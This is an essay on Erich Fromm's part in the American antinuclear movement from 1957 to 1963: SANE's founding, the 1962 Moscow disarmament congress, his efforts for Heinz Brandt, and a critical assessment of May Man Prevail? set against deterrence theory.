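# Erich Fromm's antinuclear activism, SANE and May Man Prevail? (1961)

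## What Fromm did in the peace movement, 1957 to 1963

Erich Fromm (1900–1980) was a German-born psychoanalyst and social critic who became one of the better-known intellectuals in the American campaign against nuclear weapons. In 1957 he helped start the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which became the largest peace group in the United States within a year. In his 1961 book *May Man Prevail?*, he argued against the premises of American Cold War policy. He wrote that Washington misread Soviet aims and that one side could begin to end the arms race without waiting for a treaty.

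Fromm came from a Jewish family in Frankfurt, took a doctorate in sociology at Heidelberg in 1922 and then trained as an analyst in Berlin. He joined the Frankfurt Institute for Social Research in 1930 and left for New York in 1934, after the Nazis had taken power, according to Anderson's short biography for the New School, where Fromm taught for many years. *Escape from Freedom* (1941), on why people who have gained freedom may flee from it into submission, made him well known. In 1949 he moved to Mexico City, and in the mid-1950s he joined the Socialist Party of America. His horror of war went back to 1914, when as a schoolboy he watched hatred of foreigners take hold around him. Even so, Morgan (2024) points out in *‘Positive freedom’ and ‘love of life’* that Fromm did not think himself naturally inclined to political activism.

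By the mid-1950s the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, which use an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion and can be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. Both countries tested them in the open air. The explosions threw radioactive dust, or fallout, high into the atmosphere. It came down far from the test sites, including on pasture, and so got into milk. The policy behind the weapons was deterrence, which meant preventing an attack by threatening to destroy or cripple the attacker in return. President Eisenhower's administration relied heavily on nuclear arms for this. The Eleanor Roosevelt Papers Project's *National Committee for a SANE Nuclear Policy* says SANE was founded because of that reliance and a general anxiety about the arms race.

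### How SANE began

Accounts of SANE's founding differ on the place and month. Scott (2024), in *National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE)*, starts with a meeting of antinuclear activists and pacifists in Philadelphia in April 1957, led by Norman Cousins, editor of the *Saturday Review*. History News Network's *An Anniversary to Celebrate If You Oppose War* starts in New York on 21 June, when 27 prominent Americans met at the invitation of Cousins and Clarence Pickett, a former secretary of the American Friends Service Committee, the Quaker relief organisation. The Eleanor Roosevelt project places the founding in the New York apartment of the writer Lenore Marshall. These accounts probably describe stages of the same process. The Philadelphia group was an ad hoc body, and its officers didn't settle on a name until September.

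The public first heard of SANE on 15 November 1957, from a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* headlined "We Are Facing a Danger Unlike Any Danger That Has Ever Existed". Its forty-eight signers called for an immediate end to nuclear test explosions and for United Nations control of outer space, as The Harvard Crimson's *Professors Request End of Arms Race* (1957) reported the next day. Much of the text was moral and almost pastoral in tone. It described a "deep uneasiness" among Americans, attributed this to their "living half a life", and urged them to "rediscover our moral strength".

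SANE's founders had meant only to inform the public about nuclear testing. But thousands of people wrote to the tiny national office, paid to reprint the advertisement in other newspapers or called local meetings, and the informal group became a permanent organisation. By the summer of 1958 it had 130 chapters and about 25,000 members, according to History News Network.

Fear of fallout drew many people to SANE. Before the American tests planned for the summer of 1958 at Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific, SANE bought another full-page advertisement, with a huge mushroom cloud on it. Time's *How Sane the SANE?* reported, with evident distaste, that the advertisement cited scientists' warnings of harm to thousands of babies and told readers to write to Eisenhower, Vice President Nixon, congressmen and editors, or to organise a group of their own. That autumn the American, British and Soviet governments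 stopped testing while they negotiated. History News Network credits popular pressure, which may be too generous, since the Soviet Union had announced a halt first and Washington followed.

### How large Fromm's part was

Homer Jack, SANE's executive director in the early 1960s, gives the fullest account of Fromm's involvement in the organization. Jack (1987), in *Die Friedensbewegung und Erich Fromm* ("The Peace Movement and Erich Fromm"), counts Fromm among the founders, with Cousins, Marshall, Pickett and the Socialist leader Norman Thomas, and credits him with proposing the name. The name was the adjective "sane", not an acronym, and Fromm thought it suited a rational opposition to the arms race.

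Two years earlier he had used the same word in the title of *The Sane Society* (1955), where he asked whether a whole society, and not only a person, can be mentally ill, and argued for democratic, humanistic socialism as the cure. Fromm wrote there that the first condition of any recovery was to remove the threat of war, though nuclear disarmament was not the book's main subject. Anderson and Morgan both trace the committee's name to this book. That agrees with Jack's story but does not confirm it, because a committee could have borrowed the word from a well-known book without Fromm present.

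Jack also places Fromm in the inner circle of strategists from 1957 until around the time of the test ban treaty of 1963, and remembers him giving advice at policy meetings in Marshall's apartment at the Dorset Hotel in Manhattan. Officially, Fromm was only a sponsor, someone who lent his name. The programme that SANE (1960) printed for a rally at Madison Square Garden on 19 May 1960 lists him among about fifty national sponsors, including Martin Luther King, Linus Pauling and the architect Walter Gropius, and among the sponsors of the New York committee. He was not on the board of directors, which Cousins and Pickett co-chaired and which included Marshall, Thomas and Jack.

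Other accounts differ on Fromm's role in founding SANE. Peace Action, which SANE eventually grew into, names Cousins and Pickett as the heads of the founding group in its own history and does not mention Fromm. Anderson calls his role central, and Morgan calls him a co-founder. Jack was in a position to know what happened at the meetings, but he was writing thirty years later, in a tribute. It seems that Fromm was an early adviser with some influence who very likely supplied SANE's name, while Cousins and Pickett ran the organisation.

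It is uncertain whether Fromm signed the first advertisement. The Harvard Crimson named nine of the 48 signers, including the theologian Paul Tillich, the novelist John Hersey and the critic Lewis Mumford, and Scott adds Eleanor Roosevelt. Fromm is not among these ten. Jack recalls that Fromm lent his growing prestige to SANE's national advertisements but does not say which ones.

The sources also don't show what Fromm did during the worst crisis of SANE's early years. In 1960 Senator Thomas Dodd charged that Communists had infiltrated the organisation. Paradowski (2022), in *SANE (National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy)*, judges Cousins's response confused. SANE's own inquiries found that some members did have Communist ties. Congressional investigators eventually cleared the leadership, but by then, according to Scott, membership had dropped sharply and several prominent sponsors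 had resigned. Neither Paradowski nor Scott mentions Fromm in connection with the crisis, and Jack's memoir doesn't mention the crisis at all.

Fromm did not leave SANE, since Jack still has him as a sponsor after the summer of 1962. When the New School set up a committee to look into Bernard Stern, a teacher who had refused to testify to the Senate about alleged Communist affiliation, Fromm wrote that dismissing teachers for opinions they no longer held endangered democracy. This suggests some sympathy for the SANE members under suspicion in 1960, but the cases are not quite the same, because the argument in SANE was partly about people who might still be Communists.

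In 1960 SANE published a fourteen-page pamphlet, which a library catalogue lists as *Sane comment* (Fromm, 1960). Its contributors included Pickett, Thomas and the union leader Walter Reuther. Fromm's essay "The Case for Unilateral Disarmament" appeared in the journal *Daedalus* that autumn. He was also an original sponsor of the Committees of Correspondence, a peace group centred in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The Harvard Crimson printed the group's August statement in *Unilateral Steps Toward Disarmament*.

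### Moscow, July 1962

Jack thought that Fromm's greatest contribution to disarmament in these years was a trip to Moscow. Fromm went for a congress of the World Peace Council, a body founded in 1949 that many Western peace activists regarded as a well-financed arm of Soviet foreign policy. Its president was J. D. Bernal, an eminent British scientist and Communist. According to the Marx Memorial Library's *World Congress on General Disarmament and Peace*, which tells the story from Bernal's side, he left a scientists' meeting in London in September 1961 convinced that the council's next congress should deal only with disarmament. By then the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing, and the United States had followed.

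In the spring of 1962 Bernal visited America and met a group of peace leaders, including Thomas and the pacifist A. J. Muste, at Jack's house outside New York. Bernal wanted delegates known for their independence, including social democrats. He offered to treat several of them as his personal guests and let them address the congress jointly from the platform. SANE and the American Friends Service Committee had both refused to endorse the congress or send official delegates. Pauling, himself a SANE sponsor, publicly attacked SANE for refusing. As a compromise, the peace leaders decided that Fromm and Jack would go as individuals, at their own expense, with a statement that twelve other Americans had also signed.

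The twelve included Thomas, Muste, the sociologist David Riesman and the economist Seymour Melman. Most of them had been listed as directors or sponsors in SANE's 1960 programme, so a good part of SANE's leadership was represented in Moscow, though SANE itself did not attend. Cousins did not sign. Jack recalled that Cousins was by then busy with his private diplomacy between Washington, Moscow and the Vatican.

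Fromm and Jack spent several days in Paris in early July finishing the text. They did not entirely trust the organisers to circulate it, so they had it translated into Russian and French and made hundreds of copies. Jack flew with the copies, while Fromm, who did not usually fly, took the train through Berlin with his wife.

The congress ran from 9 to 14 July. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, gave the main speech. The library puts attendance at 2,000 delegates from ninety countries, while Jack remembers 2,500 people, 110 of them American. Bernal kept his promise and gave Fromm and Jack a prominent place in a plenary session in the Kremlin. Fromm asked Jack to speak for both of them.

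The statement had 54 paragraphs on nine pages. It began by agreeing with the World Peace Council that nuclear war would be an irreversible catastrophe, and it acknowledged a strong desire for peace in the Soviet Union. It then said that the American peace groups criticised their own government when they disagreed with it and tried to judge all governments by one standard, so they condemned both American and Soviet nuclear tests. Peace organisations in the Soviet bloc, it said, took their government's side whether it was calling for disarmament or building bigger bombs.

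Later parts criticized both powers for using disarmament talks as propaganda. Fromm wrote most of a passage proposing that a country begin disarming unilaterally and continue even without an immediate response. The closing part, which also drew on his ideas, called for both sides to accept the borders left by the Second World War and for China to be included in the negotiations.

Jack said that the World Peace Council had protested against the current American tests, as he and his colleagues had, and the delegates applauded loudly. When the applause died down, he asked whether the council would join the Americans in opposing the Soviet tests that were about to begin, and the hall was completely silent.

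Some delegates agreed with him. The journalists Claude Bourdet of Paris and Kingsley Martin of London drafted a minority report, in which they argued that peace organisations could achieve only limited results together until all of them could criticise the governments they normally supported. Eighty-five people signed it, a small share of the congress. Their meetings led to an independent international confederation, founded at Oxford in 1963, which never became a serious rival to the World Peace Council.

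Officials were less friendly. Alexei Adzhubei, Khrushchev's son-in-law and the editor of the government newspaper *Izvestia*, heard the speech and said at a reception afterwards that he would like to throw Fromm and Jack out of the country. Within two weeks, the executive director of Freedom House, an American anti-Communist organisation, wrote to the *New York Times* that the Americans who took part had only added to the confusion the congress was meant to create. In Britain, the *Spectator*'s *The Peace Game* (1962) said that most of the British delegates must now be feeling "either shoddy or disillusioned".

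Jack also answers the opposite complaint, that the fourteen had served the Cold War by publicly separating themselves from the World Peace Council. He admits that the separation made it easier to work for peace in the United States, where some of the McCarthy-era atmosphere remained, but denies that this was the motive. He writes that he and Fromm would have supported the council whenever its policy was right, provided they were as free to criticise it when it was wrong. He also admits that the statement gave arguments to the American right, but calls this a consequence of honesty; in any case, the facts about the council were no secret. His defence of the signers' motives is convincing, and the criticism from Freedom House makes it hard to see them as Washington's instruments. It does not show that the speech changed any Soviet policy, and Jack claims only that the speech made matters modestly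 clearer. He and Fromm came home more certain than before that Moscow controlled the council.

### The case of Heinz Brandt

Fromm's second purpose in Moscow concerned Heinz Brandt, a German Communist of Jewish family who had survived eleven years in Nazi prisons and camps, including Auschwitz. After the war Brandt became a party official in East Berlin, but he lost his position when he sided with the workers in the uprising of June 1953. He fled to the West in 1958 and wrote for the metalworkers' union paper. East German agents abducted him from West Berlin on 16 June 1961, and a secret trial the next year sentenced him to thirteen years, according to dissidenten.eu's *Heinz Brandt*. The Gedenkstätte Berlin-Hohenschönhausen's *Heinz Brandt*, published by the memorial at the prison where he was interrogated, adds that a young woman drugged him before the abduction. Jack remembers that Brandt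 travelled to East Germany and received fifteen years for espionage, but he is wrong about both the journey and the length of the sentence.

Fromm had been working on Brandt's case for weeks before the Moscow congress. BRACERS (2014), the catalogue of Bertrand Russell's papers, lists a letter of 30 May 1962 in which Fromm asked Russell for advice, help and a meeting before the congress. It also lists a letter of 26 June in which Otto Brenner of the metalworkers' union thanked Fromm for his efforts, and Russell's answer of 1 July that he would do anything Fromm advised. During the congress Russell cabled Khrushchev from England on Brandt's behalf.

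In Moscow Fromm raised Brandt's case with East German delegates and senior Russians. He and Jack had planned to mention Brandt in the speech but took the passage out, hoping their restraint would influence the East German authorities. This was a concession, because both men had come to speak with complete openness. Brandt stayed in prison for almost two more years. In January 1964 Russell gave up private appeals, called for public protest and returned an East German peace medal, according to BRACERS.

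East Germany released Brandt later in 1964, and credit for his release was immediately disputed. In August, Russell's foundation replied to a newspaper article that had mainly credited Amnesty International, insisting in a letter listed in BRACERS that Russell had secured the release. dissidenten.eu lists Amnesty and the German trade unions among the campaign's organisers. Fromm helped start the international effort in 1962, but nobody can say how much difference his part made.

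### *May Man Prevail?*

Before he went to Moscow, Fromm had already set out his case at length in *May Man Prevail? An Inquiry into the Facts and Fictions of Foreign Policy* (Fromm, 1961). He wrote the book between late 1960 and the late spring of 1961, at first under the title "Is Peace Still Possible?", and finished it before the Berlin Wall went up in August 1961 and the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September. He begins with general premises about how societies change and how people reason, or fail to reason, about politics. In the long middle of the book, he examines the Soviet system, considers whether Moscow was bent on world domination and what purpose its Communist ideology served, and then discusses China and Germany. His proposals for peace come after these chapters.

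## Why Fromm thought societies fail to avert disasters they can foresee

Fromm's opening premises are meant to explain how a society can see a disaster coming and still not change course. In what he calls anticipatory change, a society adapts voluntarily and peacefully before events force it to. In catastrophic change, it fails to adapt in time, and war or collapse forces the change. Fromm asked whether the two Cold War blocs would keep to their courses to the end or could "anticipate certain changes and arrive at a solution that is historically possible", a line from the book quoted in *Erich Fromm on Peaceful Coexistence* (Marcus, 1962).

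Fromm thought a society was unlikely to avert a disaster it could foresee, and his first reason was the character of its members. A society works only if most of its members do what it requires of them. An industrial economy, for example, needs people who arrive on time and work steadily all day. Threats are a poor way to get this from millions of people, so upbringing and work shape them to want to do it. Fromm called the result social character, and in *The Sane Society* he described it as people "wanting to act as they have to act" (quoted in Koch, 1990, *Erich Fromm's Humanistic View of Man and Our Divided World*). Social character is useful while conditions stay the same, but it becomes an obstacle when they change, because people are emotionally attached to the old arrangements and argument alone doesn't change that.

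Elites resist change because their income, rank and power depend on the existing order, and they usually have the means to defend it. Most other people go along because they have come to worship that order, which Fromm called idolatry. They see their own institutions and way of life as simply good and those of other groups as bad. La Presse Anarchiste's *La pensée d’Erich Fromm (3)* (1963), a French summary of his thought, describes how Russians saw Americans as slaves under the whip of Wall Street, while Americans assumed that Russians wanted only to conquer the world and rule it with a club. People who think this way regard any fundamental change as a betrayal, so they put it off until a catastrophe brings it about.

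Fromm thought anticipatory change was possible, though rare. As evidence, he cited Western workers, who had won a much larger share of wealth and political influence without the revolution Marx expected, and Britain, which gave up India in 1947 without fighting a war to keep it.

Workers' gains and Britain's withdrawal from India are thin support for a rule about societies in general, and neither is a clear case of anticipatory change. Workers made many of their gains after strikes, two world wars and a revolution in Russia that frightened employers everywhere. Britain left India when the Second World War had nearly bankrupted it, and the violence of partition killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. If these count as anticipatory, the category is loose, and a historian could add the British Reform Act of 1832 or Norway's peaceful separation from Sweden in 1905. Selection is also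 a problem, because averted disasters leave much less of a trace than those that happen. In 1987, before most of the harm had occurred, governments agreed to phase down the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, though Fromm could fairly have replied that this did not require anyone to give up an idol.

Fromm's argument would hold even if societies changed in time to avert half of the disasters they foresaw, because a nuclear war might leave nobody able to learn from it. Earlier catastrophes left survivors who could. Catholics and Protestants, whose wars Fromm compared with the Cold War, fought for thirty years in Germany and then worked out terms for living side by side.

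### The thought barrier and other explanations

Avoiding this outcome took political will, which Fromm thought depended on telling primary values from secondary ones. Primary values are the ends a society exists to serve, above all human life and its free development. Secondary values are the arrangements that serve those ends, such as a form of property or a nation's rank in the world. Fromm regarded confusing the two as idolatry. Donald Brennan, a mathematician and arms-control specialist, contributed to *Arms Control* (1960), the special issue of *Daedalus* in which Fromm's essay on unilateral disarmament appeared. Brennan separated physical survival from political survival and from the survival of a standard of living. He granted that a country which disarmed alone and did not resist might survive physically, but thought it unlikely to survive politically. For anyone who, like Fromm,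 counts political freedom as primary, the distinction between primary and secondary values does not settle what to do.

The other requirement was to break what Fromm called the thought barrier, made up of clichés, ideological rituals and fixed habits of thought that hide the alternatives to a dangerous policy. One cliché was the phrase "free world" for an alliance that included the dictatorships of Franco and Salazar. Another part of the barrier was the habit of reasoning from what an enemy could possibly do without asking how probable it was. Fromm did not expect a general cure. In *Foreword II in Escape from Freedom*, Fromm (1965) wrote that it might take a thousand years for people's emotions to catch up with their intellects, but that even a small gain in objectivity could now decide whether the human race survived.

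Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who advised the president on science, saw the same pattern and explained it more simply. In his foreword to the Daedalus issue, he remarked that nations take an interest in fire protection only after the house has burned down. He thought Americans had turned away from arms control because they supposed it was too complex and too secret for ordinary citizens. They also had almost nothing to read about it, since few people had worked on it. If Wiesner was right, part of the thought barrier was ignorance, which research could reduce.

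Marcus, reviewing the book for a Trotskyist journal, objected that the capitalist class was sane and had no delusion to cure. He argued that it was following its own interests, which included war economies, and compared calling it paranoid to judging a man-eating tiger by the villagers' standards. Fromm had already conceded some of this in his premise about elites, but he assumed that they had an overriding interest in avoiding nuclear war because they would die in it with everyone else.

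A speech by the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., then an assistant to President Kennedy, provides evidence against Marcus. The speech accompanies Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Deterrence Under Fire* (1962). Schlesinger said that American government purchases fell from $82.9 billion in 1945 to $30.8 billion in 1946, a drop equal to about a quarter of the national product, and that the economy absorbed the drop. Defence spending in the early 1960s was only about an eleventh of the product, so American capitalism could have survived without the arms race. Particular firms and services might still have lost a great deal, and determined opposition from a few losers can be enough to block a policy.

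The economist Barbara Ward (1961), in *There Is Still a Riddle Wrapped in the Russian Enigma*, admired the book but thought that Western distrust was partly common sense. Soviet negotiators had kept discussing controls on nuclear tests while their government secretly prepared a new series. A fixed habit of thought can be correct, and Fromm's concept gives no way to tell when it is. That requires evidence about the opponent, which Fromm examines in the middle of the book.

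### The argument against deterrence

In the 1960 essay Fromm applied this way of thinking to deterrence. He defended complete unilateral disarmament, the unconditional dismantling of one country's military establishment, but admitted that neither superpower would accept it soon. In practice he proposed only limited unilateral steps. He argued the extreme case because he thought working through an unacceptable position might help break the thought barrier.

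Fromm considered what would happen if deterrence failed and what would happen if it held. In case it failed, strategists such as Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation had begun to estimate how many Americans would die and how fast the country could recover. Fromm thought that calmly treating the death of 30, 60 or 90 per cent of a population as acceptable was close to pathological. He also thought the estimates left out the psychological effects on survivors. According to *Doomsday on a Small Planet* (Chase, 1961), Fromm answered Kahn in *May Man Prevail?* by predicting a mass psychosis worse than the one that followed the Black Death. People who had witnessed and taken part in such cruelty would be very unlikely to cherish freedom afterwards, so the war would destroy the democratic life it was supposed to save.

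Fromm states this as psychological fact, but it is less certain. West Germany and Japan became stable democracies within a few years of mass bombing and, in Germany's case, mass murder. But both had an intact, wealthy outside power to occupy and rebuild them, and there might be no such power after a full nuclear exchange.

Fromm thought people would lose their freedom whether or not deterrence worked. If it did work, they would live indefinitely beside "the poised missile, the humming data processor connected to it", and the radiation counters and seismographs set up to register an attack. He expected most people to respond with fright, hostility and callousness, and eventually to become indifferent to the values the weapons protect. The state would gain power, because an arms race requires a strong state and leaves it to decide whether much of humanity lives or dies. A reviewer for Kirkus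 Reviews summarised the book's version of the argument, writing that deterrence would "most likely" destroy civilisation and would "certainly" destroy democracy even if it kept the peace. The review states the second claim more confidently, although the evidence for it is weaker.

This second branch rests on Fromm's older criticism of industrial society. He wrote that people in the West had made producing and consuming the goal of their lives. At work, managers fitted them into a production team. In their free time, advertisers told them what to like, though they believed they were following their own taste. The technical and bureaucratic system they had built now made their decisions for them. Fromm thought they were more likely to become "robots" than slaves, and he saw the same trend in the Soviet Union.

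Fromm attributed this trend to technology, population growth and the centralisation of corporations and governments, not to the arms race. But he thought the arms race would take the trend past the point of no return, because people who live in fear of extinction and plan the mass destruction of others lose the capacity to revive the humanist values that might reverse it. Fromm (1967), in *Foreword II in Fromm Let Man Prevail*, later suggested that life had become too unattractive to produce a strong reaction against the danger of universal destruction. Deterrence therefore produces a condition that makes people less likely to resist it.

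Fromm returns to this thought in the book's closing lines, which La Presse Anarchiste printed in French. He writes that there is still time to change course, but that if people do not act soon, they will lose the initiative, and the circumstances, institutions and weapons they have created will turn against them and decide their fate.

Defenders of American policy rejected this picture. In the Air & Space Forces Magazine article, a historian at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and missiles, wrote that nobody had ever given a specific example of the military running national policy, as critics claimed it did. That is a fair challenge to a conspiracy theory, but Fromm thought that the officials in charge were themselves following where the system led. Wiesner, who had spent years working on defence, described something similar. Because each side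 soon matched the other's advances, each was in effect running an arms race with itself, and the logic of that race seemed to require building every weapon that anyone could invent.

### How risk accumulates

Fromm distrusted deterrence even if war was unlikely in any given year. In a note to the essay, he quoted the National Planning Association, an American research group, which argued in a 1958 report that the probability of war "totalled over time increases, becoming a certainty" if nobody finds an alternative.

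Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war is 2 per cent every year and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of avoiding war for fifty years is then 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the chance of at least one war in that time is about 64 per cent. A risk that looks tolerable to a government with a four-year term therefore makes war more likely than not over a working life.

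This calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. Nobody knows the yearly risk, and it surely isn't constant, since a year with a crisis over Berlin or Cuba is far more dangerous than a quiet one. The years aren't independent either, because a crisis may frighten leaders into being careful or leave a grievance that starts the next one. And the word "certainty" is wrong if the risk falls fast enough. If it began at 2 per cent and halved every year, the total would never reach 4 per cent. The calculation also covers only one policy. Unilateral disarmament carries its own yearly risk of attack or coercion, which accumulates in the same way. Fromm acknowledged this danger and judged it much the smaller of the two, but he had no numbers for either.

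### The case for stable deterrence

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and conflict, argued in the same issue of Daedalus for reducing the yearly risk of war while keeping the weapons. He thought the likelihood of war depended mainly on the state of military technology, and that the most dangerous feature of the weapons of 1960 was the advantage they gave to whoever struck first. If each side fears that the other may strike first, each has a reason to hurry in a crisis, and a false alarm can start a war that neither wants.

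Schelling's remedy was to build forces that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate, but were not much good for starting a war. Missiles on submarines might be an example, since an enemy can't easily find them and their commanders don't have to fire quickly to avoid losing them. Oddly, weapons that could destroy only cities might be safer than accurate ones that could hit the enemy's missiles, because neither side would be tempted to strike first. The two populations then served as hostages for good behaviour on both sides. None of this required trust, because even two governments that hated each other shared an interest in avoiding accidents and panic.

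This is a better answer to Fromm's first branch than anything his essay allows for. If changes of this sort cut the yearly risk from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the chance of war over fifty years would fall from 64 per cent to about 5 per cent. But Schelling conceded that existing policies and prospects "cannot promise security from a major thermonuclear war". He also warned that a measure that looked stabilising one year could help an attacker the next, and that his kind of arms control might cost more than an ordinary arms race.

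His plan also leaves the second branch untouched, since the missile stays ready to launch. Fromm knew this literature, and Chase reports that he considered arms control a form of permanent deterrence and a variety of armament. Schelling would hardly have disputed that description. He said openly that measures against surprise attack were meant to preserve a nuclear striking force, and that this was hard to reconcile with the usual talk of steps towards disarmament. Fromm also expected the danger of accidents to rise as more nations acquired the bomb.

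### What the absence of nuclear war shows

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the sixty-six years since the two essays appeared. If the chance of such use had been 10 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding it for this long would have been about 1 in 1,000. At 5 per cent a year, it would have been about 3 in 100, and at 2 per cent, 26 in 100. The record is therefore strong evidence against a yearly risk as high as 10 per cent, but it is quite compatible with the risk in the illustration and with a risk close to zero.

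Nor does the absence of war show that deterrence prevented it. Perhaps neither side ever wanted to attack, as Fromm believed of the Soviet leaders. That belief is somewhat at odds with the first branch of his argument, because deterrence should work best on sane leaders who want to survive. He answered that sane leaders also blunder, as they had in 1914. In October 1962, such a blunder nearly led to war. Fromm (1964), in *Second Preface in May Man Prevail*, called Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba a "considerable blunder" but still regarded him as a realist who wanted an understanding with Washington.

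The Cuban missile crisis supports both sides of the argument. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles under threat, as deterrence theory predicts, but only after days in which war was a real possibility. The crisis also fits poorly into Fromm's account of change, which left little room for societies to learn from near misses. The American and Soviet governments did learn something from this one. In 1963 they set up a direct line between their capitals and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

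Much of what they built afterwards is now gone. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Joint Statement from High-Ranking Former Officials and Nuclear Experts Across the Globe* responded by calling for new talks and continued restraint on testing. The International Erich Fromm Society's *Nuclear disarmament must not remain an empty promise* (2026) announces that the society has also signed an open letter on disarmament. If the yearly risk rises again, the quiet decades are a poor guide to the coming ones.

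### Whether people lost their freedom

The second branch of Fromm's forecast has held up less well than the first. He wrote that even if deterrence worked, people would lose their freedom, in the sense of not being subordinate to an all-powerful state. Five years later, in the 1965 foreword, he listed evidence against this: the courage and success of the American civil rights movement, a trend towards liberalisation in the Soviet bloc and the resistance of the United States to totalitarian influence. He did not withdraw the forecast, because he thought that nuclear weapons and computers, which often outdid people in speed and accuracy, had made people feel smaller and more willing to become automatons. But American democracy outlasted the Cold War, and much of Eastern Europe gained political freedom in 1989, after four decades of nuclear deterrence.

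Fromm's remaining claim, that people's character has become harder and more like a machine's, is difficult to test. He gave no measure of it, and because he held that people are under an illusion about their own freedom, their reports of feeling free can't be evidence against it. Comparing countries helps a little. Sweden gave up its plans for a nuclear bomb in the 1960s and became no less bureaucratic or fond of consumption than Britain, which kept its nuclear weapons. This suggests that the arms race added little to a trend that by his own account had other causes. But Swedes also lived within range of the missiles, so the comparison isn't decisive.

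Fromm was more accurate about who decides on nuclear war. The arms race did give governments a power over life and death that voters cannot check in time. An American president can order a nuclear attack without the consent of Congress, and the missiles would land within about half an hour.

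## How Fromm judged Soviet intentions, and how his forecasts fared

Fromm's case for disarming first depended on his prediction of how the Soviet leaders would respond. In his 1960 Daedalus essay, he proposed judging an opponent by what he will probably do rather than what he could possibly do. He thought Americans constantly did the opposite when they argued about arms, and he compared their reasoning to a paranoiac's.

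Fromm gave the example of a paranoid man who believes that his wife, children and colleagues are plotting to kill him. Such a plot is possible, so a doctor can only tell him that it is extremely unlikely. This doesn't persuade him, because the mere possibility is enough for him. To judge how likely the plot is, he would have to look at the facts and, Fromm added, have a certain amount of faith in life.

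Fromm gave a fuller account in 1974, when Senator J. W. Fulbright asked him for a statement for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearings on détente, the easing of tension between the two powers. In *Remarks on the Policy of Détente*, Fromm (1975) described a person who will not touch a doorknob for fear of a dangerous bacillus. He suggested that people think this way more about foreign policy than about their own lives because they know less about it, and without the facts they fall back on abstract possibilities. He also linked this habit to a craving for absolute security. Since no such security exists, people who pursue it can never stop, and they cripple their lives in the attempt. Fromm recommended "optimal security", which means accepting some risks because removing them would require too great a sacrifice.

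In *May Man Prevail?* Fromm also invoked projection, the psychoanalytic term for attributing one's own unwanted impulses to someone else. Hausdorff, in *Erich Fromm* (1972), quotes him as writing that the enemy "appears as the embodiment of all evil" because people project onto him the evil they feel in themselves. Fromm compared this to the fear of witches, a delusion shared by whole communities of otherwise competent people.

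### Trusting an opponent's sanity

Opponents of disarmament usually argued that the Russians could not be trusted. Fromm agreed, if trust meant confidence in their morals. He thought political leaders anywhere would do things for the state that they would never do for private gain. But trust can also mean confidence that an opponent is sane, in the sense that he wants to survive and his methods bear some proportion to his aims. Such an opponent is somewhat predictable even if he lies. Fromm thought Khrushchev and his colleagues were sane in this sense and that Hitler had not been.

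Fromm explained in a note to the essay that a government attempting the impossible, such as equality in a country too poor for it, will produce fanatical leaders, as happened with Robespierre in France and Stalin in Russia. He thought the Soviet Union of 1960 was solving its economic problems, so he was not surprised that realists ran it.

This theory has not held up well. The Soviet economy stagnated from the 1970s, but Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader in 1985, was not a fanatic. China in 1960 was in the middle of the Great Leap Forward, an attempt to industrialise a poor country within a few years that ended in one of the worst famines in history. By Fromm's reasoning its leaders should have been irrational, yet in the second preface to his book he insisted that they were not adventurers and would respond sensibly to trade and recognition.

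Ernest Pisko raised a broader doubt in *All Conflicts Are Mistaken*, his review of the book for the *Christian Science Monitor*. Pisko (1961) thought most of the available evidence contradicted Fromm's belief that people are rational and can settle any dispute by rational means. Fromm's test requires only that a few leaders in Moscow want to stay alive, not that people in general be rational. But their sanity matters only if an observer can recognise it, and in the 1930s many experienced politicians thought they could bargain with Hitler.

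### When an unlikely disaster matters most

One objection to Fromm's rule is that a sensible person considers how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is, so an unlikely disaster can deserve more attention than a likely but minor problem. Most houses never burn down, but people still buy fire insurance because a fire would ruin them.

Suppose, for illustration, that America would face a 20 per cent chance of Soviet domination if it disarmed and a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war if it kept its weapons. Someone who compared only the probabilities would keep the weapons, but anyone who thought nuclear war more than twice as bad as Soviet domination would disarm. Considering the size of the harm can therefore help Fromm's case, but it can also help his opponents if they think Soviet rule would be permanent or that most people would survive a nuclear war.

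In practice Fromm did weigh one danger against another when he judged the risks of disarming much smaller than those of the arms race. This is a reasonable way to argue, and the objection about fire insurance doesn't refute it. But it makes the diagnosis of paranoia largely unnecessary. An American general who put the chance of Soviet aggression at 5 per cent, and thought that too great a risk, would disagree with Fromm about numbers and values without being paranoid.

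The diagnosis fits a narrower group, those who refused to consider any agreement without proof that Moscow could not cheat or attack. Fromm was surely right when he told the senators that nobody can supply such proof, so demanding it rules out every agreement while the risks of the arms race continue.

### A conservative state with a revolutionary creed

Fromm based his estimate of Soviet conduct on the country's history. As he told it in the essay, Lenin and Trotsky had wanted to spread revolution across Europe, partly because they thought Communist Russia could not survive alone. When the European revolutions failed, Stalin killed most of the old Bolsheviks and turned to industrialising Russia as fast as possible. He used terror to extract capital for factories from the population, as Western capitalism had earlier done through economic pressure. By Khrushchev's time the factories existed,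 so the government could allow more consumption and use less terror. Fromm thought the Soviet Union's rulers were by then no more revolutionary than the Renaissance popes were followers of Christ, and he called the system that had resulted "one of the most conservative, class-ridden regimes anywhere in the Western world".

He then argued that such a regime would gain little from conquest. It had its own raw materials and labour, and a 2 or 3 per cent rise in productivity would be worth more to it than any territory it could seize. Occupying Western Europe would mean sending tanks against workers, including Communists who had no idea how much coercion the Soviet system would impose on them. That could set off revolts in Eastern Europe or Russia. Fromm conceded that Moscow might use military superiority to expand its influence in Asia and Africa, but he doubted that Washington would start a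 nuclear war to prevent this, even if it kept its weapons.

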